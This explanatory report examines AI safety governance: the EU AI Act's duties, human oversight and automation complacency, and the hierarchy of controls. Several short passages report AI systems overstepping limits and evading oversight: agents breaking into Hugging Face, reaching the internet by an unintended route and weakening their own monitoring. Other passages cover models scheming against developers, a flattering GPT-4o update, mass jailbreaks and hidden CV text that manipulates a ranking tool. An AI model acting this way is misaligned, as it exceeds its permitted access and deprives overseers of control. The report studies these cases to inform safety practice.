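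The halts so far have been short. OpenAI's pause in September lasted 11 days. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. A company that halted for longer would lose its position if competitors carried on. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its models outgrew its ability to control them.

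Both companies now favour common rules on the pace of development, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. A halt would require much of what containment requires, including reliable measurements, outside inspectors and someone with the authority to say no. OpenAI's proposal would base the limits partly on how well a model predicts text, but it does not specify who would enforce them. Outsiders can't verify the company's figures, and its chief scientist acknowledges that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories.

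## The EU AI Act: quality management duties and accuracy requirements

No one enforces OpenAI's proposed limits, but regulators can impose fines under the European Union's AI Act. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires both model fixes and organizational safety management from the same companies. Its strictest duties cover **high-risk** systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a notice from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, lists critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement as examples.

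The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it at work.

### What Articles 15 and 17 require

*Article 15*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires the system itself to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, but gives no number. The provider must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how accuracy was measured. The system must also withstand errors and attacks. For example, a tool that ranks job applicants shouldn't put someone at the top because he hid flattering text in white letters on his CV. If the tool keeps learning from recruiters' choices, the provider must limit feedback loops, in which the tool learns from decisions that its own rankings influenced.

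The word "appropriate" is vague, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the rules on robustness and cybersecurity. Under the original law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), Article 9 on risk management requires a provider to test its system against measures and numerical thresholds set in advance. The provider chooses these itself, but they must suit the system's purpose.

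Article 17 is about the organization. It requires a **quality management system**, a set of written policies, procedures and instructions for building and maintaining the product. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17* lists 13 elements, which cover four broad areas:

- how the company designs, develops and tests the system, how often it repeats the tests, and how it manages later changes
- how it collects, labels, stores and filters data
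- how it manages risks, monitors the product after sale and reports serious incidents
- who is responsible for what, which records the company keeps, what resources it needs, and how it deals with regulators and customers

This is close to the safety management systems used in aviation, but it has two gaps. The 13 elements don't include a channel for employees to raise concerns, although the Act separately protects whistleblowers. They also leave out staff training. A different article used to require companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but since July 2026 it has only required them to take measures to support that understanding.

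Four other articles connect the two remedies:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Look for foreseeable risks, including from misuse, and reduce them, throughout the system's life |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, put trained people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and suspend its use if it seems dangerous |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale |
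| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents, investigate them and correct the cause |

### A hiring tool that overlooks returning parents

Suppose a vendor sells an applicant-ranking tool to 400 small employers, and an update changes how the tool treats gaps in a CV. The vendor tests the new version on 10,000 past applications. Of these, 400 came from people, mostly women, returning to work after several years at home with their children.

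| Applicants | Number | Judged correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning parents | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| Everyone else | 9,600 | 8,832 | 92% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,112 | 91% |

Of the 160 returning parents who are suitable for the job, the tool shortlists only 40. The vendor looks only at the last row and truthfully declares an accuracy of 91%.

Somebody then has to notice the problem. Article 26 requires employers to monitor the tool, but a small employer might get only five such applicants a year. Normally two of them would be shortlisted, and now usually one or none is. A fair tool would also shortlist at most one of the five about a third of the time, so the employer has little reason to be suspicious. The applicants don't know how the tool ranked them.

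The vendor is in a much better position to notice the problem. Across all 400 employers, the tool ranks 2,000 returning parents a year and shortlists about 200 of them, when it should shortlist 800. Article 72 requires the vendor to analyse such data, but the vendor will see the pattern only if it counts returning parents, or at least women, separately.

Companies have avoided collecting the data needed to check for bias against some groups because privacy law restricts it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets both providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when they strictly need it to detect or correct bias. That would have made it easier for the Dutch student grants agency to check its risk profile.

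Once the vendor sees the figures, it probably has to report a serious incident, because the definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on sex discrimination. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the report is due within 15 days of the vendor or an employer becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, but no deadline starts until one of them notices the problem.

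The vendor must also investigate, assess the risk and correct the tool. It must inform the authorities before it alters the tool in a way that could hide the cause. This preserves evidence that investigators would need to tell an old fault from a new one, as with Waymo's school bus violations. The vendor doesn't have to wait for permission, so the rule need not delay an urgent fix. Employers who have reason to think the tool is harmful must stop using it.

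The Act has weaker rules on who checks the correction. Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before sale, but among the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, only biometric systems currently do. The hiring vendor assesses its own product and reassesses it after a substantial change. The national regulator must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving an incident report. It can demand documents and test the tool, but it largely decides for itself how thoroughly to test the corrected version. Bodies that enforce discrimination law can also get the vendor's documents, though since the amendment they request them through that regulator.

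The vendor could therefore retrain the tool, declare an accuracy of 92% and close the case without anyone outside the company confirming that the tool is shortlisting returning parents again. A regulator could ask the vendor what NHTSA asked Tesla, which was how much improvement the company expected and how much it got.

### Process rules, performance rules and the PIP implants

Article 17 is a process rule, which governs how a company works. Article 15 resembles a performance rule, which specifies what a product must achieve, but it sets no threshold, so an inspector can't fail a product on a measurement alone.

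Process rules suit harms that nobody can specify in advance. Lawmakers are unlikely to set a minimum shortlisting rate for parents returning to work, but a vendor that takes Article 9 seriously might consider them. Process rules also stay useful longer than numerical limits. Face recognition has improved so much since 2020 that a limit based on good software from that year would now let poor products through.

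However, a company can have an approved quality management system and still sell a dangerous product. The best-known example is Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, audited and approved PIP's quality management system. PIP nevertheless filled many of its implants with industrial silicone not approved for medical use, and hid the evidence before the auditors' announced visits. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010 by inspecting the factory after a rise in reports of ruptured implants. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine the implants, but had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements.

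Defenders of process rules can fairly reply that PIP lied, and that a performance threshold would not have stopped the company either, because it could have sent good implants to the laboratory. The auditors lacked an unannounced check of the product, which the EU's later law on medical devices requires at least every five years, with tests on samples. An inspector could check a hiring tool the same way at much lower cost, by running made-up applications through the live product without warning the vendor.

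PIP is also a single case of fraud, so it can't show how often companies with approved systems sell dangerous products. Measuring the effect of quality management on safety would require comparing similar device makers with and without such systems, but European law requires nearly all device makers to have one.

The main advantage of a performance rule is that outsiders can check compliance without trusting the company's paperwork. But the result depends on what the rule measures. If the law required sepsis models to have an AUROC of at least 0.90, version 2 of Epic's model at Mass General Brigham would have passed under one definition of sepsis and failed under another. The hiring tool would have passed a 90% accuracy rule while rejecting three-quarters of the suitable returning parents.

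Performance rules work better when lawmakers can specify the harm. The amended Act bans AI systems that create realistic intimate images of people without their consent, as Grok did. If a system isn't meant for this but can foreseeably do it, the provider needs safeguards that "reliably prevent" such images. People can still disagree about which safeguards are reasonable, but an inspector can test the system by requesting such an image.

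The two kinds of rule therefore complement each other. The Act's bigger weakness for hiring tools is probably that it does not require outside testing, since a numerical threshold would add little if only the vendor measured it.

### Postponed duties and unfinished standards

The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect, so their results cannot be judged. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses listed in Annex III, but the amendment moved this to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The European Union says it delayed the duties because technical standards and national enforcement authorities were not ready on time.

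The standards define phrases like "appropriate level" in terms an engineer can follow. If the EU officially recognises a standard, a company that follows it can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the law, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why.

The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers the quality management system. The law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes how the October 2025 draft translated Article 17 into controls that companies can carry out and audit. The standards bodies adopted the final version on 12 July 2026, and it has applied since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A standard on risk management was still a draft in May, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and no standard on accuracy had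 been published by the end of July.

The amendment did not postpone the incident reporting duty in Article 73, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk. It is therefore unclear whom the duty binds in the meantime. The Commission's guidance on reporting was due by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced only a draft almost eight weeks later.

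Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A vendor that sells one copy of its hiring tool before December 2027 can go on selling the same version indefinitely. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The exemption could discourage model fixes, because a vendor that rebuilds a flawed tool has to meet all the new duties. Many hospitals kept the first version of Epic's sepsis model long after a better one came out, and the exemption gives vendors a reason to let customers keep outdated versions.

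The exemption will also create a comparison group, since old and new hiring tools will be on sale at the same time under different rules. But vendors with weak products may rush to sell them before the deadline, which would make the newer tools look better even if the duties had no effect. Reported incidents will also rise once reporting is compulsory. Regulators would learn more by running the same test applications through both groups of tools, starting before December 2027.

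The amendment will let small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies meet some parts of Article 17 in a simplified way, an option that only the very smallest firms had before. This saves money, but the size of a software company has little to do with how many people its product can harm, since a product from a vendor with 20 employees could rank millions of applicants.

### Separate duties for general-purpose models

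A vendor may build its hiring tool on a **general-purpose model**, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that it can't retrain. The vendor could add a filter or change the instructions, but a deeper correction would depend on the model's developer. The Act therefore requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the developer will provide. If the model's developer also sells the hiring tool, the Commission's AI Office supervises the tool instead of a national regulator.

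Developers of general-purpose models have also had duties since August 2025. Those who develop the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from attack and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) does not cover those reports. A voluntary code of practice describes how to meet the duties. Companies can rely on the code if the Commission finds it adequate, but following it does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following a recognised standard does.

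These duties already applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so they were not enough to prevent the break-in. That is weak evidence against them, because the Commission could not fine developers of such models until the following month. The agents were also taking part in an internal test, and it is less clear how far the Act applies to such tests.

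## Whether better models make people less careful

The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to put trained people in charge of oversight, partly so that someone catches the errors the model still makes. But a person who rarely finds an error may stop looking for one, so a model fix could weaken the human check behind it. Three different effects can cause this:

- **Risk compensation** means that people take more risk because they feel protected. A driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely, and a company may give a better-behaved AI agent access to more of its systems.
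- **Automation complacency** is reduced checking by people who supervise a system that is usually right. The driver takes no new risk on purpose, but he stops watching the road.
- **Loss of skill** occurs when people no longer practise a task because a machine does it for them. They then do it worse without the machine, even when they are paying full attention.

The best-known study of risk compensation, published by the economist Sam Peltzman in 1975, examined US rules that had required carmakers since the 1960s to fit seat belts, padded dashboards and other protection. Peltzman argued that drivers had responded by driving more dangerously. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died, and total deaths did not fall. Most later research has found that compensation cancels only part of a safety gain. For example, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav concluded in 2003 that US seat belt laws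 had saved lives, and found no significant sign that belted drivers put other people in more danger.

### How a better model can let more errors through

Suppose people check everything a model produces. The rate at which errors get through is then:

errors that get through = the model's error rate × the share of its errors that people miss

| Model's error rate | Errors people catch | Errors that get through |
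|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1% |
| 2% | 80% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% |
| 2% | 40% | 1.2% |
| 0.8% | none | 0.8% |

If a better model cuts the error rate from 5% to 2%, but people catch only 40% of errors instead of 80%, the rate of uncaught errors rises from 1% to 1.2%. Checking has to get much worse for this to happen. Because the old model made 2.5 times as many errors, people would have to miss more than 50% of the new model's errors, compared with 20% before.

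A large enough improvement removes the problem, because a model with an error rate below 1% does better with no checking at all than the old model did with its checkers. When checking was very careful to begin with, a smaller decline in it is enough to outweigh the model's improvement. If people originally caught 98% of errors, the better model would give a worse result than the old one did if they caught less than 95%.

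Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* offers a simple model of why even a sensible worker might check less when the AI improves. Checking takes effort, so she does it only when the AI's answer is doubtful enough. Suppose she dislikes that effort as much as a 10% chance of being wrong. If the AI's answer has a 75% chance of being right, she checks it and, in this model, always finds the truth. If a better AI's answer has a 92% chance of being right, she accepts it, and 8% of those decisions are wrong. She is slightly better off because she avoids the effort, but her employer gets more errors than before.

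### Recruiters with better and worse tools

Dell'Acqua tested this idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications. They had to decide whom to interview on mathematical ability alone, which he knew from an international skills test. He randomly gave them one of three AI tools or none, and told them how accurate their tool was. The first 12 applications were for practice. These results, calculated from the study's regression estimates, cover the other 32:

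| Tool | Tool's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Weaker | about 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Better | about 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the weaker tool made slightly more correct decisions than those with the better one, but the gap was one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure that accounted for their confidence, the weaker tool's users did better by a margin at the edge of statistical significance. They also spent longer on each application, and this difference is much clearer. But recruiters with the better tool spent about as long as those with no tool. The weaker tool apparently made people work harder, and there is little sign that the better one made them less careful than they would have been without help.

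*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) describes a bigger problem, which is that people can make a good tool's results worse. The better tool would have been right about 85% of the time on its own, but recruiters lowered this to 74%. They must have overruled its correct advice more often than they caught its mistakes. The formula above omits this harm, which equals the share of outputs that are correct multiplied by the share of those that people overrule.

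Collins also notes that the recruiters' instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. The instructions described the company as "very pleased" with the better tool's choices but only "pleased" with the weaker tool's, which may have caused part of the effect. He doubts that a repeat of the experiment would show the difference in accuracy, but is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

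### Doctors during and after AI use

Experiments in breast screening offer stronger evidence that people rely on AI when they shouldn't. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which ten British readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cases without AI. In another experiment, 27 radiologists received suggestions from a simulated AI. When a suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists rated only 46% of mammograms correctly, down from 82%.

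Both experiments show that people follow bad AI advice, but they contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see, so they don't show how often this happens in practice. Neither compared a better AI with a worse one, so they also don't show whether people follow bad advice more as the AI improves.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined whether doctors lose skill after working with AI. Four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, then switched it on or off depending on the date. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after, all by the same 19 experienced doctors. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell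 from 28.4% to 22.4%.

This study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. As a result, the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were also slightly younger. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

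Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the procedures done with the AI switched on, which is no better than before they had any AI. If the tool helps at all, something besides lost skill was probably lowering detection in those months, such as the change in patients or the heavier workload. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

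A newer Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill among 13 doctors after they stopped using AI. It covered 5,013 colonoscopies performed before, during and after the period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that chance could easily explain. The seven less experienced doctors did better while they had AI. Without it, they found polyps in 36.3% of procedures, up from 31.9% at the start, but this difference nearly disappeared when the analysis adjusted for differences between the doctors.

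The Norwegian results don't rule out a modest decline among experienced doctors, but they probably do rule out one as large as in Poland. They aren't decisive, because every doctor went through the phases in the same order, some did very few procedures in the last phase, and the AI system and the measure of success differed from those in Poland. There is also a little evidence that AI can help doctors learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, though they studied only six doctors.

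### People who review AI-written code

Software companies usually have a person review changes to a program before they go live. AI agents now write many of these changes, so researchers have a detailed record of how reviewers behave over time.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews of code changes by AI agents, made by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for corrections fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers made an average of 22% fewer comments on the code in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Approval of code written by people fell over roughly the same months in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

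Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because people who merely trusted the agents more would still have inspected the code just as closely. But reviewers who inspect just as closely will also find less to comment on if the code is better, and the agents' makers updated them during 2025. The study is observational and did not measure code quality, so it can't distinguish complacency from well-founded trust.

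Reviewers say they are more careful with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they require more evidence to approve AI-written code than human-written code. About 44% said they would block an AI's change if they still had doubts, compared with 19% for a person's. These are self-reports, and reviewers may be less careful in practice after hours of reviewing. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Singh and colleagues told 385 developers that either a person or an AI had written a change. The label made no clear difference to the developers' decisions, but they accepted more faulty changes when the code was complex.

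### When organizations relax

The fatal Uber crash in Tempe involved automation complacency both in the car and at the company. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also found that Uber's weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against automation complacency contributed to the crash, and it attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's cars had driven that route so often that the operator had good reason to expect an uneventful trip, and her managers may have expected the same of the whole programme.

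Uber had also gone from two operators to one a few months earlier. The timing is consistent with good performance leading companies to cut monitoring, but it doesn't show that performance was the reason, because Uber could have made the change to save money whether or not the software was improving.

Better models could plausibly make people less careful. Organizations can see what they spend on monitoring but not the accidents it prevents, so a long period without accidents makes the spending look wasteful. Marais and Leveson describe a loop in which success lowers the sense of risk and organizations then relax their oversight, but they don't measure how often this happens. The cuts at Twitter aren't evidence of this loop, because they followed a change of owner rather than a run of good results.

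Some indirect evidence comes from open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines how often a second person reviewed changes to their code. The rate stayed at about 80% for changes without traces of AI, but dropped below 30% for accounts that submit large numbers of changes automatically. Reviewers may have been unable to keep up with the volume, which can reduce checking even if the model hasn't improved.

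To get better evidence, companies would need to record how many hours people spend checking each 1,000 outputs, and what share of errors they catch, before and after every model update. If they updated teams at different times, they could then see whether checking falls after each team's own update. Without such records, it is reasonable to suspect that better models lead firms to cut oversight, but the claim remains unconfirmed.

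### Keeping people careful, or doing without them

Managers can directly measure how well reviewers check a model's work by planting known errors. Airports do this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags to see whether screeners notice. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 outputs a week from a model with a 2% error rate, and a manager secretly adds 30 known errors. If reviewers find 12 of the 30, they are catching about 40%, with a plausible range of 23% to 59%. Ten such weeks would narrow the range to about 34% to 46%. Planting errors also raises the share of faulty outputs from 2% to nearly 5%, which gives reviewers more reason to look. The planted errors have to resemble the model's real mistakes, and someone must remove every one that the reviewers miss.

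Warnings and training seem less dependable. Tesla drivers learned how long they could ignore the reminders. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong AI advice misled doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and taking a second look when one person approves many changes in a row, but they did not test either idea. Rotation brings in people who haven't got used to the agent, though they may also know less about the program. Rotation can't restore lost skill unless people regularly do the work themselves. Developers quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) say that reviewing is a skill they learn by practice, so a team that reviews less now may review worse later.

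A minimum staffing rule protects the check from budget cuts. In the earlier example, one reviewer who catches 40% of errors leaves an error rate of 1.2%. A second reviewer who independently catches 40% would reduce that to 0.72%, below the old model's 1%. The benefit will be smaller if both reviewers miss the same errors or if each relies on the other to catch them.

Removing the human check is sometimes the best answer. Collins recommends this for simple prediction tasks like the recruiters', where people made the result worse. The case for this is stronger when the task has a clear right answer and nobody needs an explanation. Real hiring decisions involve more than mathematical ability, and a rejected applicant may want a person to reconsider.

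In a more careful example from medicine, Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which AI supported the reading. AI support reduced the reading work by 44%. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group. Before reducing the radiologists' work, the researchers had arranged to count the cancers that the new process missed.

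Replacing the human reviewer with a second AI is less proven. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found in code, but not the number of serious ones, and did not save the developers time. A company that drops human review should at least have people check a random sample of outputs. Otherwise, it may not notice when an update makes the model worse.

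## Whether engineering fixes outrank administrative measures, and how to divide effort

If reviewers can't be relied on to stay alert, a company has a reason to spend its money on fixing the model instead. Workplace safety specialists generally prefer, for example, putting a guard on a saw to training the people who use it. Some AI researchers want developers to rank engineering fixes above administrative measures in the same way.

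### The hierarchy of controls

The **hierarchy of controls** ranks safety measures by how well they generally work. *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), lists five levels. The guide doesn't cover AI, so the last column of this table is an analogy.

| Level | In a workplace | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Switch off a chatbot, or take away an agent's permission to delete files |
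| Substitution | Replace solvent-based ink with plant-based ink | Replace the model with a safer one |
| Engineering controls | Put a barrier between the worker and the machine | Block every payment above €500 in code |
| Administrative controls | Train workers, rotate jobs, ensure rest breaks | Train reviewers, add staff, set up reporting procedures |
| Personal protective equipment | Provide gloves and goggles | Tell users to check the chatbot's answers |

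The measures near the top protect people without depending much on what anyone does. If a company removes a chemical from a building, nobody there can inhale it. A mask protects a worker only if they wear it properly on every shift, and a manager has to keep supplying masks and checking that people use them. For this reason, engineering controls can cost more at the start but tend to cost less to run, according to NIOSH.

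Elimination and substitution are easiest while people are still designing a process, before others depend on it. A hospital that is deciding whether to buy a risk score can avoid its hazards by not buying it. Two years later, the wards may have arranged their rounds around the score, which would make it harder to remove.

Employers can still use the lower levels, especially while they prepare something better. But an interim measure has to protect people adequately until then, and the FAA's directive to pilots between the two 737 MAX crashes did not.

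### Where AI remedies belong

Withdrawing an AI system eliminates the hazards that the system creates. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reports that Air Canada suspended its chatbot after an incident that cost the airline only US$482 in refunds, plus legal costs. Withdrawal can also bring back the hazards of whatever the system replaced. For example, if Waymo had stopped its cars during school hours, its passengers would have travelled with human drivers.

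Removing a single permission is harder to classify. If a company removes the delete permission from an AI agent's account, the agent can't delete customer records whatever anyone tells it to do, so the company has eliminated that one hazard. NIOSH lists limiting access to dangerous machinery as an administrative control, which suggests that limiting an agent's access belongs there too, but in a factory the machine keeps running, and a worker can ignore a sign or borrow a key. Telling employees not to let the agent delete anything would be an administrative control.

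Removing an agent's access to records works only if the agent has no other route to them. OpenAI's agents found another route to the internet through a shared internal service. An employee in a hurry can also restore an agent's old access in a minute, whereas a factory that has got rid of a chemical has to buy it again. So the company also needs an administrative control on who may change permissions.

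A hard limit on actions is an engineering control. For example, an agent may still try to make a wrong payment, but the payment system blocks it. NIOSH notes that the most effective engineering controls prevent users from modifying them. An AI agent might modify its own controls, as when OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring during routine programming work. The limit should therefore be in a system the agent can't edit.

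A filter that classifies requests as harmful or harmless gives weaker protection than a fixed limit because it sometimes misclassifies them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests has the same weakness. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven developers. These attacks show that the models' refusals are not hard limits, although the total doesn't show how often attacks fail.

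Retraining fits the hierarchy badly. It is closest to substitution, since the company replaces one version of the model with another, but it usually makes a failure less likely instead of impossible. For example, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, used a training method to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions. Feakins and colleagues report that the rate fell from over 10% to under 1%. That is a large improvement, but unlike eliminating the hazard, it leaves some failures, and their number grows with use. If people used the model ten times as much, there could be about as many cases as before.

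Retraining can also introduce new faults, just as a substitute chemical can bring new risks. For example, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made the model overly flattering. Some retraining can be undone. "Unlearning" methods, which try to remove a dangerous ability from a finished model, work in most situations, but attackers can often restore the ability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that such fragile fixes can create unjustified confidence and so lead a company to release a model it should have held back.

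Filtering the training data comes closer to elimination, because a model can't repeat what it never learned. Early evidence suggests this can keep a model from learning complex subjects in science and engineering, but it seems to work less well for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. A developer therefore can't assume a fix will be reliable just because it acts early in development.

The hierarchy of controls ranks a protection by whether it still works when a person or a model behaves badly, not by whether it is a model fix or an organizational measure. Removing a permission is an organizational measure, yet it belongs at the top. An instruction in a chatbot's system prompt changes the AI system, but it works much like a sign on a factory wall, because the model may not follow it.

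### Evidence from workplaces

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviews 100 studies of 120 safety measures, drawn from searches up to July 2015. It reports many results as **odds ratios**, which compare the odds of an injury with and without a measure. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and for rare injuries, 0.28 means roughly 72% fewer injuries.

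| Measure | Follow-up | Type of study | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls | Up to 1 year | Before and after, with a comparison group | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) |
| Engineering controls | Up to 1 year | Randomised | 0.72 (0.29–1.83) |
| Enforcement of safety laws | Up to 1 year | Before and after, with a comparison group | 0.86 (0.77–0.95) |
| Enforcement of safety laws | 1 to 3 years | Before and after, with a comparison group | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) |
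| Enforcement of safety laws | 1 to 3 years | Randomised | 0.99 (0.89–1.10) |
| Enforcement of safety laws | Over 3 years | Before and after, with a comparison group | 0.96 (0.93–0.98) |

Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that engineering controls prevent more injuries than other approaches, particularly when workers don't have to decide to use them. But they found too little evidence to estimate the effect of administrative controls, such as safety management systems. Their review therefore supports the top of the hierarchy of controls but doesn't show how much less effective administrative controls are.

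The gap between 0.28 and 0.86 also depends on what the researchers counted. The figure of 0.28 appears to combine two studies, one of safer box cutters and one of safer hospital containers for used needles and blades. The safer containers reduced container-related injuries by 82%, but they reduced all injuries from sharp objects by only 15%, about the same as enforcement's effect on injuries in general. A model fix can similarly look impressive if its developers count only repeats of the fault they corrected.

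Studies of the same hazard make fairer comparisons. In West Virginia, logging companies that replaced chainsaws with tree-cutting machines had 73% lower odds of injury than the rest of the industry. A programme in the same state that gave company representatives eight hours of training, with site visits and incentives, was associated with no change in the odds of injury (odds ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.44 to 2.27). The interval is wide, so the training could have reduced injuries substantially or increased them.

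Safer needles reduced injuries more in hospitals that removed the old ones. Needlestick injuries fell by 51% and 80% in two studies of such hospitals, but by 22% in a third study where staff could still get the old needles. Similarly, an improved AI model protects people only where it replaces the old version, and many hospitals using Epic's sepsis model had not switched.

One result goes against the hierarchy. At a metalworking site in Norway, managers made eye protection compulsory and fired workers who ignored two warnings. Eye injuries fell 93%, from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and stayed low for ten years. Goggles are at the bottom of the hierarchy, but they did better than most of the engineering controls in the review. The study followed a single site with no comparison group, so something else may have helped. It still suggests that a rule can work very well when it is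 simple, supervisors can check compliance at a glance, and breaking it has consequences. Few rules for overseeing AI are like that; for example, a manager can see that an employee approved an AI's answer, but not whether she read it.

### Random safety inspections

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that a Californian programme had chosen at random for a safety inspection with 409 similar ones that inspectors had not visited. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

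The word "randomized" in the title makes the study sound stronger than it is. The researchers didn't know which workplaces had been eligible for random selection but not chosen, so they had to build their own comparison group. The US Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, therefore rates the study's evidence as moderate. The review also notes that the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the result more believable. A trial in Ontario that did assign inspections at random (the randomised enforcement study in the table above) found no clear effect.

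A 9.4% reduction in all injuries can still prevent more injuries than a much larger reduction in one type, and an inspection may affect every hazard on the site. If a group of firms has 1,000 injuries a year, 50 of them from one type of machine, a guard that prevents 72% of those 50 prevents 36 injuries. An inspection programme that reduces all injuries by 9.4% prevents 94. Random inspections of companies that use AI might similarly prevent more harm than correcting any one fault, even if they changed each company only a little.

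But inspectors can only enforce the rules they have. In the review by Dyreborg and colleagues, a US needlestick law requiring safer devices reduced injuries by about a third, while a rule requiring training for surface miners produced no convincing drop. AI inspectors would have the same problem if they had to check for a training certificate or a written policy. They could do more with a concrete requirement, such as that an agent with access to medical records must have no internet access.

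### The surgical checklist

Hospitals have tested an administrative control on a much larger scale. Operating teams go through the 19 items on the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. In the first study, *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0% after hospitals introduced the checklist, and the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Within a few years, almost 6,000 hospitals had adopted the checklist or expressed interest in it.

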